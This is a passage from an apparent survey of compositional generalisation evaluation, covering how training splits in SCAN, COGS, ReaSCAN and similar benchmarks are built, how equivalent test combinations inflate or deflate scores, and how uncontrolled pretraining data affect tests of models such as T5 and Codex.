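The experiments support the claim that people tend to prefer the general rule. They also confirm that the training data do not determine the answer, because seven people learned everything in the training scenes and then scored zero on the new structures. A network that answers as they did has a different preference from most people. That matters for a model of human learning, but the score of zero does not measure how well the network combines parts.

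### Three verbs or a hundred

The "jump" split that Lake and Baroni built for SCAN has a milder form of the same problem. Only three other verbs combine with other words the way "jump" should, while the remaining verb, "turn", behaves differently and never occurs without a direction. With so few verbs to generalise from, the training data do not clearly determine which pattern "jump" follows.

In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added verbs such as "swim" and "clap", which follow the same rules as "walk", and discarded original examples so that the training set did not grow. "Jump" still occurred once, by itself, and the test was unchanged. As the number of verbs rose, the scores of an ordinary LSTM and Transformer rose until they were nearly perfect. With enough verbs, a Transformer did well with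 only 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number.

The frequency of "jump" cannot explain the improvement, because the word now appeared in only one of some 13,000 examples, far less often than in the original experiment. The change was in the evidence about verbs in general. The network's representation of "jump" also moved closer to those of the other verbs.

Further experiments show what kind of evidence helps:

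- The new verbs have to occur in several combinations each. When a tenth of them had 500 composed examples, three tenths had 10 and the rest had one, the networks struggled to generalise.
- The bare command is not essential. When the single training example was a longer command such as "jump twice", the networks failed with the original verbs but were nearly perfect with a hundred.
- The method also works for several withheld words at once. With ten of them, the best Transformer got 94.5 per cent right.
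- Larger networks generalised worse, although all sizes were nearly perfect on a random split. The more verbs there were, the less the size mattered.

COGS already has many such supporting words, with 80 verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 names that show how its three bare words should behave. When Patel and colleagues removed some of these supporting words but kept the training set the same size, scores fell. They conclude that the number of supporting words at least partly explains the difference between COGS and SCAN on this kind of test.

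### More kinds of noun phrase

Moisio and colleagues applied the same idea to structures. They first repeated Wu and colleagues' experiment with participial phrases ("a leaf painting the spaceship") under a separate label, and a Transformer got 32.0 per cent of the modified subjects right. When they kept the phrases on subjects but removed them from objects, the score fell to 0.2 per cent. The phrases on subjects should have been enough if low variable numbers and word order had been the obstacle.

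Their explanation is that the network has to discover that noun phrases are interchangeable. If one kind of phrase occurs only on subjects and another only on objects, there seem to be two separate categories of noun phrase. Phrases that occur in both places suggest that there is only one. To test this, they added more kinds of noun phrase to a reformatted COGS, but never put a prepositional phrase in a subject. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

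| Added to the training data | Modified subjects correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7% |
| Participial phrases on subjects | 6.2% |
| Participial phrases on objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plural nouns | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of modifier | 92.4% |

The first row includes extra sentences of the original kinds to match the size of the largest training set, so the gains do not come from the amount of data. Verb tenses add no new kind of noun phrase, and their small effect is within the variation between runs. The last step is less convincing than the others because the invented modifiers come close to showing the network the answer. They have their own labels, but they consist of a linking word and a noun phrase, just as a prepositional phrase does.

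Moisio and colleagues accept that Geiger and colleagues' condition is sufficient for a fair test but deny that it is necessary, since it would rule out structural generalisation altogether. They also reject Jabbar and colleagues' conclusion that the hard case is ill-posed, because the experiments show only that it is harder than the easy one. Their table partly supports them, since it shows that a network can learn to handle a structure in a role where it has never occurred. But the network did so only after the training data had made the general rule much more plausible, and Jabbar and colleagues say that such support for the rule was missing.

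### What becomes of the earlier failures

Patel and colleagues conclude that earlier work underestimated standard networks. The near-zero scores on "jump" accurately measure what a network learns from three example verbs, but they do not show that it cannot apply a rule to a new word. The same qualification applies to the zeros on modified subjects in COGS and to the plain Transformer's failure on centre embedding at depth three in SLOG, where more varied noun phrases raised the score from near zero to around 80 per cent.

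Part of the negative verdict still holds. Patel and colleagues cite experiments in which people generalised from very little data on tasks of this kind, and they acknowledge that standard networks have a weaker tendency to compose than architectures designed for it. On SLOG as a whole, the changes by Moisio and colleagues raised the average score only from 27.7 to 47.7 per cent, and the score for subjects with relative clauses stayed below 2 per cent. The training data for Geiger and colleagues' fair task contained all the information needed by the standard networks that failed it.

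### Before withholding a combination

The narrow rule always fits the training data, because the designer has removed every counterexample on purpose. The designer can only make it less plausible, by choosing what else the training set contains. For modified subjects, a grid shows what is needed:

| Kind of noun phrase | As object | As subject |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ("a cat") | training | training |
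| With an adjective | training | training |
| With a participial phrase | training | training |
| With a relative clause | training | training |
| With a prepositional phrase | training | test only |

The original COGS has only the first and last rows, plus names. The following procedure applies to words as well as structures:

1. Write down the intended rule and the narrowest rival that fits the training data, such as "prepositional phrases modify only objects".
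2. Link the withheld item to its class. It should share at least one context, and the format of its logical form, with items that behave as the test expects. "Paula" failed without this link.
3. Fill the tested context with other members of the class, and make sure that the same members also occur where the withheld item does. Pruthi and colleagues measure a similar kind of coverage for functions and their positions.
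4. Look for exceptions such as "asleep" or "turn". If the class has any, the training data must also contain a cue to which group the withheld item belongs to.
5. Use many members, each in many sentences. No formula gives the right number, so train on several versions, for instance with 3, 10, 30 and 100 supporting words, and report all the scores. Keep the total size fixed, but check that the new examples have not crowded out others. In one of Moisio and colleagues' SCAN experiments, adding 90 kinds of verb phrase lowered accuracy on "jump" from 93 to 76 per cent.
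6. Check the outputs for the withheld combination too. When Patel and colleagues gave "jump" the output WALK, a Transformer got nearly everything right, because it had already produced WALK in every kind of command.
7. Write out how a learner could get from the training examples to each expected answer. Jabbar and colleagues recommend publishing these routes with the benchmark. If two equally good routes lead to different answers, drop the item.
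8. If nothing else can fill the context, as with nesting deeper than any in training, report the case separately as a test of what the learner prefers, and collect people's answers for comparison.

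## Checking how new the test combinations are

A combination that never occurs in training can still be easy if the training data contain an equivalent one. In SCAN, "jump twice and jump" and "jump thrice" are different commands, but both require the output JUMP JUMP JUMP. A designer who compares only the wording will count one as new even if the network has learned the other.

Pruthi and colleagues argue that a test combination should count as new only if its effect is new. They studied this with chains of functions because a program can compute every chain's effect.

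### Different chains with the same effect

Each input in the experiments contains a chain of function names and one or two strings of six letters. The network has to output the result of applying the functions in order. The test chains contain the same functions as the training chains, but in orders that never occur in training.

One set of six functions manipulates strings:

- Sort puts the letters in alphabetical order.
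- Mode returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first one if there is a tie.
- Filter keeps only the vowels.
- Shift replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet.
- Concatenate joins two strings.
- Union lists each letter of two strings once.

The other set consists of six random one-to-one mappings. Each is a lookup table that replaces every letter with a different one and never uses the same replacement twice.

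Two chains F and F′ are equivalent over a set of inputs S if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S. Here are two chains of string functions applied to three words:

| Input | Filter, then mode, then sort | Mode, then sort, then filter |
|---|---|---|
| planet | ae → a → a | a → a → a |
| bridge | ie → e → e | b → b → nothing |
| crypts | nothing | c → c → nothing |

The two chains give the same output for "planet", because its alphabetically first letter is a vowel, and for "crypts", because it has no vowels. They give different outputs for "bridge". Pruthi and colleagues used random strings of six different letters. The alphabetically first letter is a vowel in 34.8 per cent of such strings, and 23.6 per cent have no vowels, so the two chains give the same output for 58.4 per cent of inputs. Other pairs of chains, such as "sort, then mode" and "mode, then sort", give the same output for every input.

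Two different chains of random mappings hardly ever have the same effect. Pruthi and colleagues compared every pair of these chains on 1,000 random strings and found no matches.

To describe a whole split, they calculate the share of test chains that have an equivalent in training:

δ = (test chains with at least one equivalent in training) / (all test chains)

### Scores with and without equivalents

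Pruthi and colleagues trained small Transformers on 100,000 examples. Some learned only from the final outputs, while others also learned to write out the result after each function. The networks got 90 to 100 per cent right when they applied chains from training to new strings.

On new chains of random mappings, the networks trained only on final outputs got nothing right, even when the chains had just two functions, while the networks that wrote out each step were nearly perfect. Pruthi and colleagues then added a function that returns its input unchanged, so moving it within a chain creates an equivalent chain. After this addition, the networks trained only on final outputs also became nearly perfect.

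Missing information is unlikely to explain the zeros, because one-to-one mappings can be reversed. Suppose "A then B" is missing from training, but "A then C", "D then C" and "D then B" are present. Applying "A then C", then "D then C" in reverse, then "D then B" gives the same result as "A then B", because C and D cancel out. The training set contained 24 of the 30 possible chains of two functions, so a missing chain could almost always be worked out this way.

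For the string functions, Pruthi and colleagues varied the share of test chains that had an equivalent in the training data. Each chain contained six functions, which can be arranged in 720 orders. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained only on final outputs.

| Test chains with an equivalent in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
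| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

The highest score is below 100 per cent partly because some equivalents give the same output for only some inputs, and partly because some groups of equivalent chains are small. In the experiment with the function that changes nothing, networks had to be trained on four or five members of a group before they could handle the rest.

These results suggest that the networks learned which reorderings leave the result unchanged, but did not learn to apply the functions one after another. Even the networks that wrote out each step took shortcuts with the string functions. They sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate results, which never happened with the random mappings.

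Designers can also create equivalent chains by accident. If they pad short chains with a function that changes nothing, to make all chains the same length, many test chains will have an equivalent in training. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that such padding raised the scores in an earlier study of random mappings.

### The 1 per cent threshold

The definition requires equivalent chains to agree on every input, but Pruthi and colleagues built their splits with a much looser criterion. They linked two chains if their outputs matched on more than 1 per cent of 1,000 random inputs, then grouped all chains connected by these links. Two chains can therefore count as equivalent even if they disagree on almost 99 per cent of inputs. If chain A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to one group even if A and C never agree. The 720 chains formed only 14 groups.

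Pruthi and colleagues repeated the experiment with stricter thresholds:

| Agreement needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy, no test chain has an equivalent | Accuracy, all test chains have one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

Removing the equivalents at a threshold of 95 per cent hardly lowers the score. Pruthi and colleagues explain that many weaker equivalents, such as chains that agree on 60 per cent of inputs, remain in the training data and also help the networks. They chose the low threshold to remove all the weaker equivalents too.

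A low threshold may also make some endings rare in training, because the chains in one group tend to end with the same few pairs of functions and the whole group is withheld. Some of the drop in score could then come from unfamiliar endings rather than new effects. The random mappings, where the score was still zero, are cleaner evidence because their chains have no equivalents at any threshold and a random split keeps the endings familiar. For functions like sort and filter, it is safest to report results at several thresholds, as in the table.

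### Coverage by position and by neighbour

Pruthi and colleagues use the term module coverage for how well the training data show each function in the contexts where the test uses it. They measure differences in coverage in two ways. The first compares how often each function occurs in each position:

D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ Σ_f qⱼ(f) log(qⱼ(f) / pⱼ(f))

Here k is the length of the chains, and pⱼ(f) and qⱼ(f) are the shares of training and test chains with function f in position j. Suppose there are two functions and each comes first in half of the test chains, but one comes first in 90 per cent of the training chains. The first position then contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 to the sum. If the training shares matched the test shares, it would contribute 0. The measure becomes infinite if a function appears in some position in the test chains but never in that position in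 the training chains, whereas compound divergence cannot exceed 1.

The other measure, D_pair, applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring functions. For instance, it can show that sort often follows filter in the test data but rarely in the training data.

To vary the position measure, Pruthi and colleagues favoured half of the functions in each position in training and the other half in the test. At the strongest setting, a favoured function had 220 times the weight of the others. Accuracy fell as a result, including for networks that wrote out each step. For the random mappings, changing the neighbouring pairs mattered less, and accuracy held up until some pairs were missing from training altogether.

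Favouring some functions also reduces the number of distinct chains, which fell from 360 to 50 in one experiment. Pruthi and colleagues therefore trained other networks on equally few chains, but without the imbalance in positions. The comparison showed that the imbalance itself lowered accuracy, although its effect for the string functions was smaller than it had first appeared.

### Equivalent programs in LiveCodeBench

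For each of its programming problems, LiveCodeBench contains several programs that compute the same outputs in different ways. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, to predict a program's output for a given input.

One experiment used nine problems with six programs each. Its three training sets each had 100,000 examples and included four of the six programs for none, five or all nine of the problems. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the nine problems substantially when the training data contained equivalent programs, but only a little when it didn't. The pattern was the same when random strings replaced the function names, so the model had not just linked names to answers.

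This is weaker evidence than the experiments with chains, because programs for the same problem also take the same kind of input and tend to give similar answers, and a model could benefit from either. Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement.

### Unseen local structures

The share of equivalents describes a whole test set. In *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022) predict which individual test items a model will get wrong. They study semantic parsers that output programs such as "count(filter(gray, find(cat)))".

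One way to check how new a test item is is to draw its program as a tree and look at the local structures. These are groups of two to four connected symbols, such as a function with one of its arguments, or two neighbouring arguments. The hypothesis is that a test item is hard if it contains a local structure that never occurs in training, unless training contains a similar one.

Two structures can be similar only if they have the same shape and differ in at most one symbol. Their similarity depends on how much the contexts of the two differing symbols overlap in training. For example, suppose "exists" and "most" appear under the same functions, which gives 1. They take two different arguments between them and share one of them, which gives 0.5. Their similarity is the average, 0.75.

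The easiness of a test program is

e = min over s of (max over t of sim(s, t)),

where s is a local structure in the test program and t is one in the training programs. The least familiar structure therefore decides the result. If a program has two structures that occur in training and a third whose closest match has a similarity of 0.75, its easiness is 0.75. If the third has no match, the easiness is 0, however familiar the rest of the program is.

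Bogin and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and two of BART on many splits of five datasets. The four models were either all correct or all wrong on 75 to 87 per cent of the test items, depending on the dataset. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only 16 to 57 per cent. So difficulty depended largely on the item and the training data, at least for these related models.

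The table compares three ways of predicting which items the models got right. The values are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Overnight dataset has both computer-generated questions and versions that people reworded.

| Dataset | Local structures of up to three symbols | Neighbouring symbols in the written program | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVR | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Overnight, generated | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
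| Overnight, reworded | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Schema2QA | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| ATIS | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Length had no predictive value here, but these splits withhold structures rather than long programs, so the result does not show that length is harmless in a split like SCAN's.

Bogin and colleagues also found that a version of their rule that applies to whole splits predicted difficulty better than compound divergence did. The rule has the further advantage of identifying the unfamiliar structure in each test item. A designer can therefore use it to find items that contain nothing unfamiliar, or to build a harder test by withholding a group of similar structures from training.

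### Attributes shared with the nearest training image

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero and colleagues measure how new a test image is by counting the attributes it shares with the most similar training image. If the attributes are size, colour and shape, a small blue cube could be new because the training images show every pair of its attributes but never all three together. It could also be new because no training image shows even two of them together.

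The difference matters because a network might learn "small and blue" as a single unit. It could then recognise the cube if training contained other small blue objects, without having learned to separate size from colour.

Their procedure, orthotopic evaluation, reserves some values of each attribute and limits how many reserved values a training image may have. This limit, c, is also the smallest number of attributes that a test image can share with its nearest training image. In the following example, the reserved values are "small", "blue" and "cube".

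| Image | Reserved values | Split with c = 1 | Split with c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red ball | 0 | training | training |
| Small red ball | 1 | training | training |
| Small blue ball | 2 | test, shares two attributes | training |
| Small blue cube | 3 | test, shares one attribute | test, shares two attributes |

The earlier method withheld one pair of attributes at a time, which required training a separate network for each pair. Orthotopic evaluation needs only one network for each value of c.

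Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 vision models on six datasets. Accuracy mostly rose with c. On two datasets, most models were nearly perfect when c was at least 2, meaning that test images shared at least two attributes with a training image, but struggled when c was 1. A researcher who tested only the easier condition would have concluded that the models could combine attributes freely. According to Camposampiero and colleagues, the training sets had the same size and variety at every value of c, so the similarity between training and test images accounts for the difference.

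Scores were on average 11.6 per cent lower under orthotopic evaluation than when one pair was withheld at a time. This comparison does not isolate the effect of how new the test combinations are, because orthotopic evaluation removed 40 per cent of the images from training and the other method removed only 10 per cent.

### Items that do not need the new combination

Even a completely new combination goes untested if a network can find the answer from only part of it. This happened in gSCAN, a 2020 extension of SCAN in which an agent on a grid of coloured shapes follows commands such as "walk to the red square cautiously". One split leaves the phrase "yellow square" out of training, although "yellow" and "square" both occur there in other phrases.

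Wu, Kreiss and colleagues checked these test items in *ReaSCAN* (2021). Only 62.7 per cent of them required both words to identify the target. The colour alone was enough in 25.2 per cent, the shape alone in 10.6 per cent, and either word in 1.4 per cent. A model that ignored "square" could identify the target in 26.6 per cent of the items without guessing. A related split, in which red squares are never the target in training, had the same weakness.

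This happened because the generator picked the other objects on the grid largely at random, so a grid with a yellow square often had no other yellow object or no other square. Word order did not matter, because "square red the to walk" still identifies one object.

In their dataset, ReaSCAN, Wu, Kreiss and colleagues include objects that the agent would choose if it misunderstood part of the command. For "yellow square", the grid contains a square of another colour and a yellow object of another shape. They also add longer commands in which word order matters, such as "walk to the object that is in the same row as the red circle".

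These other objects can greatly affect accuracy. On commands with two relative clauses, an LSTM-based model got 89.8 per cent right when the other objects were random but only 52.8 per cent when they were chosen to compete with the target. Both scores come from random splits, so new combinations did not cause the difference. A stronger model, which represents the objects as a network of relations, scored 98.0 per cent with random objects and 96.9 per cent with competing ones.

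With competing objects present, the stronger model still got 92.3 per cent right on the new phrase "yellow square". It got only 42.1 per cent right when the target was a red square, and 22.1 per cent when the commands contained one relative clause inside another.

### Withheld combinations that happen to be easy

The withheld combinations may also be easier than the others. This affected the medical benchmark in *DeepTumorVQA* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which uses CT scans of the abdomen. The paper grouped lesions (areas of abnormal tissue) into 12 pairs of organ and size and withheld four: small liver, large kidney, medium pancreas and small colon lesions. Every organ and every size also occurred in the remaining pairs.

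The table gives accuracy on 2,517 questions about the withheld pairs and 1,437 about the others. Some of the models could call tools that returned exact measurements from expert annotations.

| Model | Other pairs | Withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|
| M3D-Phi3, fine-tuned on the benchmark | 63.1% | 59.2% |
| Meissa, fine-tuned on the benchmark | 64.0% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.3% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with tools | 52.3% | 53.3% |
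| Meissa with tools | 40.0% | 46.4% |
| Meissa with tools, trained to use them | 50.8% | 55.2% |

All the models with tools did better on the withheld pairs. Chen and colleagues explain that these pairs happened to include some of the easiest cases to detect, such as large kidney lesions, and acknowledge that the models are not really better at new combinations. They still cite the result as support for compositional generalisation, but the easier questions could be hiding a real weakness on new combinations.

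The split withheld nothing from the models that had no training on the benchmark, so a gap between their two scores can only reflect difficulty or chance. With this many questions, chance alone could produce a gap of about three points. The untrained Meissa with tools scored more than six points higher on the withheld questions, which is good evidence that those questions were easier for a model with these tools. The fine-tuned M3D-Phi3 lost 3.9 points, and it might have lost more on questions of equal difficulty.

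A designer can remove the effect of differences in difficulty between pairs by rotating which ones are withheld. For example, twelve pairs can be divided into three groups of four, with a different group withheld in each split, so that every pair is withheld once and included in training twice. The designer can then compare each pair's score when it is withheld with its scores when it is in training.

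### Variety and quantity

More varied training data help with images too, as extra verbs did in SCAN. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained models from scratch to draw simple objects with requested properties, and made sure each individual value, such as "red", occurred in training.

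In the main experiment, the models drew four shapes in eight colours, which makes 32 combinations. Sethi and colleagues kept the total number of training images fixed and changed how many combinations the images covered. With 10,000 images, covering three quarters of the combinations instead of half reduces the number of images per combination from 625 to about 417. Accuracy on the withheld combinations still rose, and at three quarters the models drew all of them correctly. Adding images without adding combinations did not consistently improve accuracy.

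Other pairs of properties mostly followed the same pattern. When the models had to combine a position with an angle of rotation, accuracy on the angle rose from 5.6 per cent with a quarter of the combinations to 100 per cent with three quarters. The number of images in these experiments grew with the number of combinations, so they separate the effects of the two less clearly than the main experiment does.

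Combining shape with the number of objects was an exception. With three quarters of the combinations in training, the models got the shape right in only 10.0 per cent of cases and the number in 46.4 per cent. They often drew objects that touched, and the scoring program counts touching objects as one.

Berlot-Attwell, Carrell and colleagues, in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, had found a similar effect in 2023 in models that answer questions about images of coloured blocks. They withheld 29 pairs of attribute values, such as "rubber cylinder", one at a time. Even with 560,000 training examples, their main model still did 5 to 6 points worse on withheld pairs than on familiar ones. The gap depended on how many combinations the two attributes allow. It settled at 7 to 14 points when there were only six, as with two materials and three shapes, and was usually close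 to zero when there were 16 or more.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that the pairs with many combinations always involved colour, the only attribute with eight values, so colour might be easier to combine. Sethi and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the number of shapes and colours within one kind of pair. They used about 15,000 images in every case. Accuracy on withheld combinations was near 40 per cent when each shape appeared in two colours on average, between 59 and 100 per cent with four colours, and 100 per cent with six or more.

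Counting shared attributes would not distinguish a shape that appears in two training colours from one that appears in six. If images vary only in shape and colour, a withheld combination in either case shares exactly one attribute with its nearest training image. A designer should therefore also report how many different training combinations each part occurs in. Reporting the fraction of combinations used in training is not enough, because a quarter of them gives each shape two colours if there are eight colours in total, but four if there are sixteen.

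## Testing models whose pretraining data are not controlled

All the controls described so far work only if the designer knows everything the model was trained on. COGS keeps "hedgehog" out of object position in its training set, but the web pages used to pretrain a model almost certainly include sentences such as "She fed a hedgehog".

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, describe two ways in which uncontrolled pretraining data undermine the test. The pretraining text can contain the restricted word in the role that the designer withheld, and it can contain the word far more often than the single exposure example allows. They draw a comparison with a 1958 experiment in which Jean Berko asked children for the plural of the invented word "wug". If Berko had asked about a slug, a child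 could have remembered "slugs" without knowing any rule.

The original test measures whether a learner that knows "X saw Y" can also handle "Y saw X" without ever having met it. Kim and colleagues argue that if a model has already read both in pretraining, the test no longer measures this and shows only how well the model adapts to a new task when the fine-tuning data restrict certain words. This is their response to the possible objection that the split still withholds what matters because T5 never saw a COGS logical form in pretraining.

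### Scores of pretrained models

In 2020, Furrer and colleagues found that pretraining raised a small T5's accuracy from 1.4 to 84.1 per cent on SCAN's "jump" split, but only from 21.4 to 28.0 per cent on the MCD splits of CFQ. They suspected that pretraining mainly helps a model substitute similar words, because it places them close together in the model's internal representations. This would help the model treat "jump" like "walk", but would help less when whole phrases are new.

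Scores then rose quickly:

| Model | SCAN | CFQ, MCD splits | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters (2020) | 9.1% on the MCD splits | 40.9% | not tested |
| T5, 3 billion parameters (2021) | 76.3% on seven older splits | 49.5% | 84.1% |
| Codex, prompted in steps (2022) | 99.7% | 95.0% | 99.2% |

The SCAN and COGS scores in the second row come from *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021). The CFQ and COGS scores in the last row come from *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022), which also cites the SCAN score from earlier work that used a simpler version of the method.

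Drozdov and colleagues prompted Codex, an OpenAI language model for program code, without fine-tuning it. They first used a series of prompts to have Codex break each question into phrases. A program then selected 4 to 35 examples with similar phrases from a pool of 1,000 CFQ training questions. Codex translated simpler questions built from the same phrases, and finally the full question, with its earlier answers still in the prompt.

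Codex must have solved most of the structural cases in COGS, since without them it could have scored at most 86 per cent. But the method supplies part of the solution. For nested clauses, the researchers used a prompt that extracts the outermost "that" clause, and repeated it until no clause was left. They also gave Codex readable names for Freebase's properties and used the COGS notation without variables. The score therefore reflects the whole procedure, whereas a fine-tuned T5 had only its training data.

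Codex might also have seen the test data in pretraining. Drozdov and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their results, because Codex did worse without the steps. On 500 questions from MCD1, it scored 80.8 per cent when the prompt contained only questions with their queries, and 94.4 per cent with the full method. The difference shows that the steps matter, but does not show how much of the 80.8 per cent came from pretraining. That score was well above the 65.0 per cent that the three-billion-parameter T5 achieved on MCD1, although T5 had trained on almost 96,000 CFQ questions.

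Newer models do not necessarily score higher, as the results of Fu and Liu's two models from 2024 on SCAN's length split show. How researchers use a model can matter as much as how new it is.

### Replacing "hedgehog" with an invented word

Kim and colleagues restored control over words in two ways. First, they replaced each restricted word in COGS with a string of letters that does not occur in C4, the web text used to pretrain T5. "Emma liked the hedgehog" becomes "Emma liked the bahufowu", and the logical form changes to match. T5's tokeniser splits such a string into familiar fragments.

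Their other method adds a new entry to T5's vocabulary for each restricted word. Each entry has its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Since T5 never used this embedding in pretraining, it has to learn what the word does from the COGS training set alone.

They also created a test of lexical difficulty with 12,000 new sentences in which the restricted words keep the roles they had in training. If the training set contains "The bahufowu ate the cake", this test might contain "The bahufowu ate the donut". The in-distribution test set has none of the restricted words, so it cannot show whether the words themselves cause errors.

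The table gives the base-sized T5's average accuracy in per cent. Kim and colleagues trained for many steps without early stopping and checked that the models had learned the exposure examples perfectly.

| Form of the restricted words | Whole generalisation set | Lexical cases only | Lexical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words ("hedgehog") | 83.3 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| Long random strings | 68.1 | 78.6 | 78.3 |
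| Short random strings ("dvalcxw") | 69.2 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| Long pronounceable strings | 69.0 | 79.5 | 73.9 |
| Short pronounceable strings ("bahufowu") | 64.2 | 74.0 | 69.9 |
| New embeddings, random starting values | 32.3 | 36.8 | 79.3 |
| New embeddings, average of existing ones | 6.0 | 7.0 | 37.9 |
| Unused embeddings already in T5 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 40.4 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the compositional generalisation of pretrained models. They put the overestimate at 14 to 19 points based on the letter strings, and at about 51 points based on the best result with new embeddings.

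For the letter strings, most of the drop may instead come from the strangeness of the words. In the last two columns, T5 got 74 to 80 per cent right when the strange word had a new role, and 70 to 78 per cent when it had a familiar one, so changing the role does not seem to have lowered its accuracy. The comparison is approximate, because the lexical cases have 18,000 sentences and the difficulty test has 12,000, so they cannot match sentence for sentence. But a serious failure to compose should have made accuracy clearly lower for new roles than for familiar ones.

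The original 83 per cent is still misleading as a measure of what T5 can do with a word it has seen once, because it reflects both T5's ability to use a word in a new role and its exposure to words such as "hedgehog" during pretraining.

With new embeddings, T5's accuracy depends heavily on the word's role. At best, it got 79.3 per cent right with familiar roles but only 36.8 per cent with new ones. It could produce the new words, since about 97 per cent of its outputs for the lexical cases contained at least one. Kim and colleagues argue that a system that applied rules to symbols would do about equally well however the symbols were encoded. T5 does not, which is good evidence that it lacks this kind of systematicity.

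The result's implications for ordinary use are less clear. When users give a language model a new word, it is usually an unfamiliar spelling, such as a new name, and the letter strings imitate this. Experiments with people also use invented words made of familiar sounds, like "gorp". Kim and colleagues know of no human equivalent of a new embedding, though they point out that some applications add embeddings for new entities.

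### More pretraining, with uneven effects

A lack of examples cannot fully explain the failure with new embeddings, because a small T5 without any pretraining had equally few examples and did far better. Kim and colleagues found this by fine-tuning small T5 models, pretrained on different amounts of text, on COGS with new embeddings. They used Wikipedia for all the pretrained models except the publicly released T5.

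| Words or word pieces in pretraining | Whole generalisation set | Lexical cases only | Lexical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 87.4% | 90.2% |
| 1 million | 67.8% | 79.1% | 83.4% |
| 5 million | 60.2% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| 25 million | 53.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% |
| 50 million | 51.6% | 60.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 million | 78.7% | 91.8% | 94.2% |
| 1 billion | 72.2% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| 1 trillion (released T5) | 27.9% | 32.6% | 80.2% |

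Kim and colleagues describe this as inverse scaling, where performance worsens as the amount of data grows, but the pattern is too irregular to support a general rule. Accuracy fell as the data grew to 50 million, jumped at 100 million to above the level without pretraining, and then fell again. The overall correlation is weak (−0.29, p = 0.07).

Their further claim, that more pretraining damages composition in particular, depends heavily on the last row. In models pretrained on up to a billion words, the gap between the lexical cases and the difficulty test stays between 2 and 8 points. It reaches 48 points only in the released T5, which was pretrained on different text and on a thousand times more of it than the next model. The comparison shows that full pretraining can hurt in this setting, but not how much pretraining it takes or why it happens.

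### A replication and a complication

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with letter strings and added BART, networks without pretraining and two other datasets. The table gives exact match in per cent, first for pronounceable strings and then for random ones.

| Model | COGS, real words | COGS, strings | SCAN "turn left", real words | SCAN "turn left", strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 82.9 | 50.0 / 48.0 | 70.3 | 20.0 / 17.7 |
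| BART | 78.6 | 44.5 / 33.5 | 63.1 | 37.7 / 23.9 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 56.1 | 57.6 / 56.6 | 64.8 | 60.4 / 61.9 |
| LSTM without pretraining | 21.3 | 22.6 / 22.3 | 61.1 | 69.4 / 59.0 |

The COGS scores of the networks without pretraining hardly changed, as expected, since "hedgehog" is as arbitrary to them as "bahufowu". T5 beat the plain Transformer by 27 points with real words but fell behind it with made-up strings, so the two versions support opposite conclusions about which model is better. T5's score also fell about twice as much as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, so the size of the drop depends on details of the training or scoring.

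This replication does not test lexical difficulty for COGS, but the results on GeoQuery, a small set of questions about American geography, are a rough substitute. With pronounceable strings, T5's score fell from 92.5 to 89.4 per cent on a random split, and from 54.1 to 43.3 per cent on a split designed to separate combinations. The strings thus lowered the score more when the combinations were also new. However, the second split has 440 training questions rather than 600, which gives T5 less opportunity to learn the strings.

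Orhan's results show that pretraining has benefits beyond exposure to English words. On COGS, the base-sized T5 scored 83.3 per cent with pretraining and 32.3 per cent without. A multilingual version, whose pretraining text was less than 5 per cent English, scored 83.4 per cent, and CodeT5, pretrained mostly on program code, scored 82.6 per cent. A model pretrained only to translate German into French, which had presumably seen little or no English, scored 83.4 per cent, compared with 62.7 per cent without pretraining. Pretraining on protein sequences, however, lowered the base-sized T5's score to 16.1 per cent.

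Orhan takes this as evidence against Furrer and colleagues' idea that pretraining helps mainly with substituting similar words. But the COGS scores are alike partly because they are all close to 86 per cent, the limit for models that fail the structural cases. The models differ more on SCAN's "jump" split, where the English T5 scored 93.6 per cent, the German–French model 62.7, the multilingual T5 9.7 and CodeT5 5.2. English text therefore seems to help a lot when a model has to treat one word like another, though the German–French score shows that other text can help too. Testing the German–French model on COGS with letter strings would show how much of its gain depends on familiar-looking words.

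### Structures are harder to replace than words

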